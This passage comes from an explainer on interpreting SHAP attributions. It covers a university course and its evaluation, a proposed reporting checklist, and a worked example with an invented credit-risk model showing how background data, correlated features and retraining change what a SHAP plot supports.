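To find the source of an odd pattern, a designer can change one part of the process at a time. If the spike at age 38 disappears when only the background sample changes, the explainer's settings probably caused it. If the spike stays and the model's predictions also jump at 38, the plot shows a real property of the model, and the designer can check the training data next. Few of the experts Naqvi and colleagues observed clearly separated faults in SHAP from other faults.

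### What teaching exists, and how teachers tested it

The Edinburgh course had nine lectures and four practical tutorials. Besides SHAP, the lectures covered partial dependence plots and ICE curves, counterfactuals, anchors, rule extraction from tree ensembles, and a method that measures how a model changes when one training case is removed. The SHAP lecture ended with questions for debate, such as how a biased model could produce SHAP explanations that conceal its bias, and what to do about KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent.

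In the SHAP workbook, students explained a model that predicts school performance. They drew dependence plots coloured by sex to look for interactions, and wrote a paragraph explaining to a non-technical audience how the model makes decisions. For the final project, they chose their own data and model and used at least two explanation methods to persuade an imagined stakeholder to accept or reject the model. This material covers several of the seven abilities, but none of the workbook's listed questions asks what the background data are.

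Sixteen students filled in a questionnaire after the last lecture. The published quality score of 12,050 is hard to interpret because it is the sum of their answers, recoded to a scale from −100 to 100. If all 16 students answered all 12 questions, it corresponds to an average of about 4.3 out of 5. Students also rated how much the course had improved their ability to analyse a problem (4.4), design a pipeline (4) and evaluate results (4), and gave a slightly lower rating for applying the techniques.

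These ratings show that the students liked the course, but not whether they could read a SHAP plot. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 15 of the 20 participants found the questions about a second case easier than those about the first, but none of the 15 answered the second set correctly.

The students' work is better evidence. An earlier account of the course, *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), covers 19 SHAP assignments. All the students got at least six of eight questions right. They could run the code but did worse at comparing the importance of features or interpreting the graphs. The researchers did not analyse the answers systematically and had no scores from before the course for comparison.

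Bueff and colleagues conclude that most students found evaluating the output of explanation methods the hardest part. The assignments and class forum questions support this more clearly than the students' self-ratings do, which were slightly lower for applying the techniques than for evaluating their output.

In the final projects, about 89% of students used three or more methods, and most of them compared SHAP's importance scores with LIME's. Bueff and colleagues count this as a check that a feature's importance is robust, but the check is weak because the two methods measure different things. Some of the suggested teaching material also needs correcting. One sample sentence for stakeholders presents a SHAP result as the percentage of loan decisions that credit history accounts for. SHAP divides the model's scores among features, so a feature with 40% of the total bar length may have changed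 far fewer than 40% of the decisions.

Bueff and colleagues propose more practice in interpretation. Students would pause at set points to explain a plot, work out why two methods give different results on the same data, and look for problems in deliberately faulty explanations. The last exercise comes closest to training people to tell a fault in the model from one in the explainer. The proposals are sensible, but the evaluation didn't test them because they came out of it.

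Shorter courses also teach SHAP, including SciPy's *A Hands-on Tutorial towards building Explainable Machine Learning using SHAP, GINI, LIME* (2025) and CDCS's *Explainable Machine Learning (XAI)*, another course at the University of Edinburgh. A designer choosing between them should check whether the exercises cover conclusions that a plot can't support.

Research on other charts shows how a course could be tested. *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension* (2024) compared three kinds of help with reading charts of learning data, and measured about 100 students' scores again after the help had ended. One kind of help raised the later scores by about 0.55 standard deviations compared with the other two. The size of the gain may not carry over to SHAP plots, but testing people without the help shows whether they have learned anything. In the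 study by Naqvi and colleagues, novices misread the more complex plots at first and became more accurate within a session of about an hour. This suggests that practice works quickly, though nobody tested the novices again later.

### The ten-item reporting checklist

A designer who documents a model can use the checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose for studies that report attributions. Items 1 to 3 cover the question, items 4 to 7 the method, and items 8 to 10 the evidence. The right-hand column shows how they filled it in for a credit-risk model.

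| | What to state | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, the output explained, and whether the explanation covers one case or many | Boosted trees; probability of default; one applicant at a time |
| 2 | What counts as one feature, and any grouping or rescaling before plotting | The 14 columns of the data |
| 3 | The background data or reference case | 1,000 cases from the training data |
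| 4 | The value function or, for methods like LIME, how the inputs are altered | Marginal |
| 5 | How the method covers the possible sets of features, or its path from the reference | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| 6 | Which axioms hold | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and several others |
| 7 | Sources of random error, with sample sizes and seeds | Exact, so no sampling error |
| 8 | Whether the explanation changes when the model's parameters or the training labels are replaced with random ones | It does; the new attributions hardly resemble the old |
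| 9 | A measure of how well the attributions match the model, and one of how stable they are | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known problems that probably apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example shows how short such a report can be, but it has two gaps. Item 7 rules out sampling error, although the 1,000 background cases in item 3 are a sample. Item 9 should include a measure of stability, but the example gives none.

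The infidelity score in item 9 treats an attribution as a slope. To compute it, the designer nudges the inputs at random, multiplies each nudge by the feature's attribution, sums the products, and averages the squared difference between that sum and the actual change in output. For f = 3x at the average value of x, the SHAP value is correctly 0, but random nudges with a standard deviation of 0.1 give it an infidelity of 0.09. The slope, 3, would get a perfect score of 0. A poor score may therefore mean only that the attribution measures a contribution rather than a slope.

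Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It makes an attribution reproducible, but no item covers the conclusions the designer draws from it. A designer could complete all ten items and still wrongly promise an applicant that a higher salary would lower the risk by the length of its bar in the plot.

### A worked reading of an invented credit model

The lender, the applicants and the model in this example are all invented. The model estimates the log-odds that an applicant will default, using monthly salary as stated on the form (s), monthly deposits into the applicant's account (d), both in thousands of euros, and whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year (m, which is 1 or 0):

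log-odds = −2.6 − 0.6(s − 3) − 0.6(d − 3) + m × [1.2 + 0.4(s − 3) + 0.4(d − 3)]

Half the applicants have a salary of €2,000 and half have €4,000. Deposits are split the same way, and they equal salary for 90% of applicants. Half the applicants missed a payment, whatever their income. The lender approves anyone with a predicted risk below 5%. The applicant in question has a salary of €2,000, deposits of €2,000 and one missed payment. The model predicts log-odds of −1, which is a 27% risk, so the lender rejects the application.

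The designer starts with a summary plot of marginal SHAP values, using all applicants as the background. Missed payments are in the top row, with a mean absolute value of 0.6, and salary and deposits have 0.4 each. A naive reader concludes that the missed payment was the main reason for the rejection and that the lender would have approved the applicant without it.

The designer first checks the background data. The lender rejects more than three quarters of all applicants, so comparing a rejected applicant with all applicants doesn't explain the rejection. The designer therefore switches the background to approved applicants, who all have €4,000 for both income figures and no missed payment.

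| SHAP value for this applicant | All applicants | Approved applicants | Approved applicants, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −2.0 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Missed payment | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Salary | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Deposits | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Salary and deposits together | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Prediction | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The missed payment still has the longest single bar. But salary and deposits measure almost the same thing, so the designer adds their SHAP values. Income then contributes 1.6, more than the missed payment's 1.2. Income also moves to the top of the summary plot for all applicants, with a mean absolute value of 0.72. That is slightly less than the sum of the two features' separate means (0.4 each), because their values cancel out for the 10% of applicants whose income figures don't match.

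The SHAP values still don't show what would have changed the decision, so the designer plots ICE curves. The curve for salary falls by 0.4 between €2,000 and €4,000, which is half of salary's SHAP value of 0.8. But few people have a salary of €4,000 and deposits of €2,000, so the designer also changes both together, and then tries removing the missed payment.

| Change to this applicant | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
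|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 27% |
| Salary of €4,000 | −1.4 | 20% |
| Salary and deposits of €4,000 | −1.8 | 14% |
| No missed payment | −1.4 | 20% |
| Salary and deposits of €4,000, no missed payment | −3.8 | 2% |

The second half of the naive conclusion was wrong, because the lender would have rejected this applicant even without the missed payment. The table also shows that income and the missed payment interact. Raising both income figures lowers the log-odds by 0.8 for this applicant, but by 2.4 for a similar person with no missed payment.

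Finally, the designer retrains the model with a different random seed. The new model happens to ignore deposits and rely twice as heavily on salary. Its summary plot looks different, with salary at the top (0.8), missed payments below it (0.6) and deposits at zero. For this applicant, the combined value for income is still 1.6. The claim about income therefore holds for both models, but claims about salary or deposits alone depend on the seed. Real models seldom switch so neatly, and a designer should retrain more than once.

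Retraining also exposes a problem unrelated to SHAP. For someone with a salary of €4,000, deposits of €2,000 and no missed payments, the first model predicts a risk of 7% and the second 2%, so whether this person gets a loan depends only on the seed. The designer should fix this rather than just mention it beside the plot, perhaps by combining the two columns before training.

The evidence supports this sentence:

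> Compared with the applicants this model approves, this applicant's lower income adds 1.6 to the log-odds of default and the missed payment adds 1.2. The lender would have approved the applicant with an income of €4,000 and no missed payment, but neither change alone would have been enough.

### What to give colleagues who lack this training

A loan officer or manager should get the conclusion in words rather than a SHAP plot with a tutorial, because many people still struggle to understand explanations after a tutorial. *CoAX* (2026) gave participants recruited online a tutorial on the explanation interface, followed by simple comprehension questions. It excluded 165 of the 500 people, about a third, for failing them.

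Many readers also prefer text to plots. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under EU data protection law. Some found SHAP plots confusing or possibly misleading, and one reported understanding text better than plots. Dwiyanti and colleagues found that lay users rated text tailored to their background as clearer than generic text, while the difference was marginal for experts. Both studies collected opinions. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) also scored people's answers, and written stories outperformed SHAP plots by as much as 50% on one question. Some participants objected that the stories went beyond the facts, which is a real danger when a language model writes them.

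Adding notes to a plot may not be enough for people to understand it. Chromik gave 16 people coloured tables and box plots of SHAP values, with short explanatory notes that appeared when they pointed at an item. After exploring these for 10 to 15 minutes, they estimated the model's predictions for six loan requests. Six of the 16 participants did worse than random guessing would on average. One participant asked for a summary of each request. The study had no group without the notes, so it doesn't show how much the notes helped.

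For the invented applicant, the summary could leave out SHAP values and log-odds altogether:

> The model estimated this applicant's risk of default at 27%, above our limit of 5%. The estimate would have been 14% with a monthly income of €4,000, 20% with no missed payment, and 2% with both. These figures show how the model's estimate changes, but not that a higher income would make this person more likely to repay.

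The designer should keep the plot and the completed checklist on file for auditors and for colleagues who can use them. If readers must have the plot, an explanation card can show them when an interpretation is valid. Either way, the designer can check the text by asking a colleague who has read it whether the lender would have approved this applicant with twice the salary. If the colleague says yes, the text needs rewriting.
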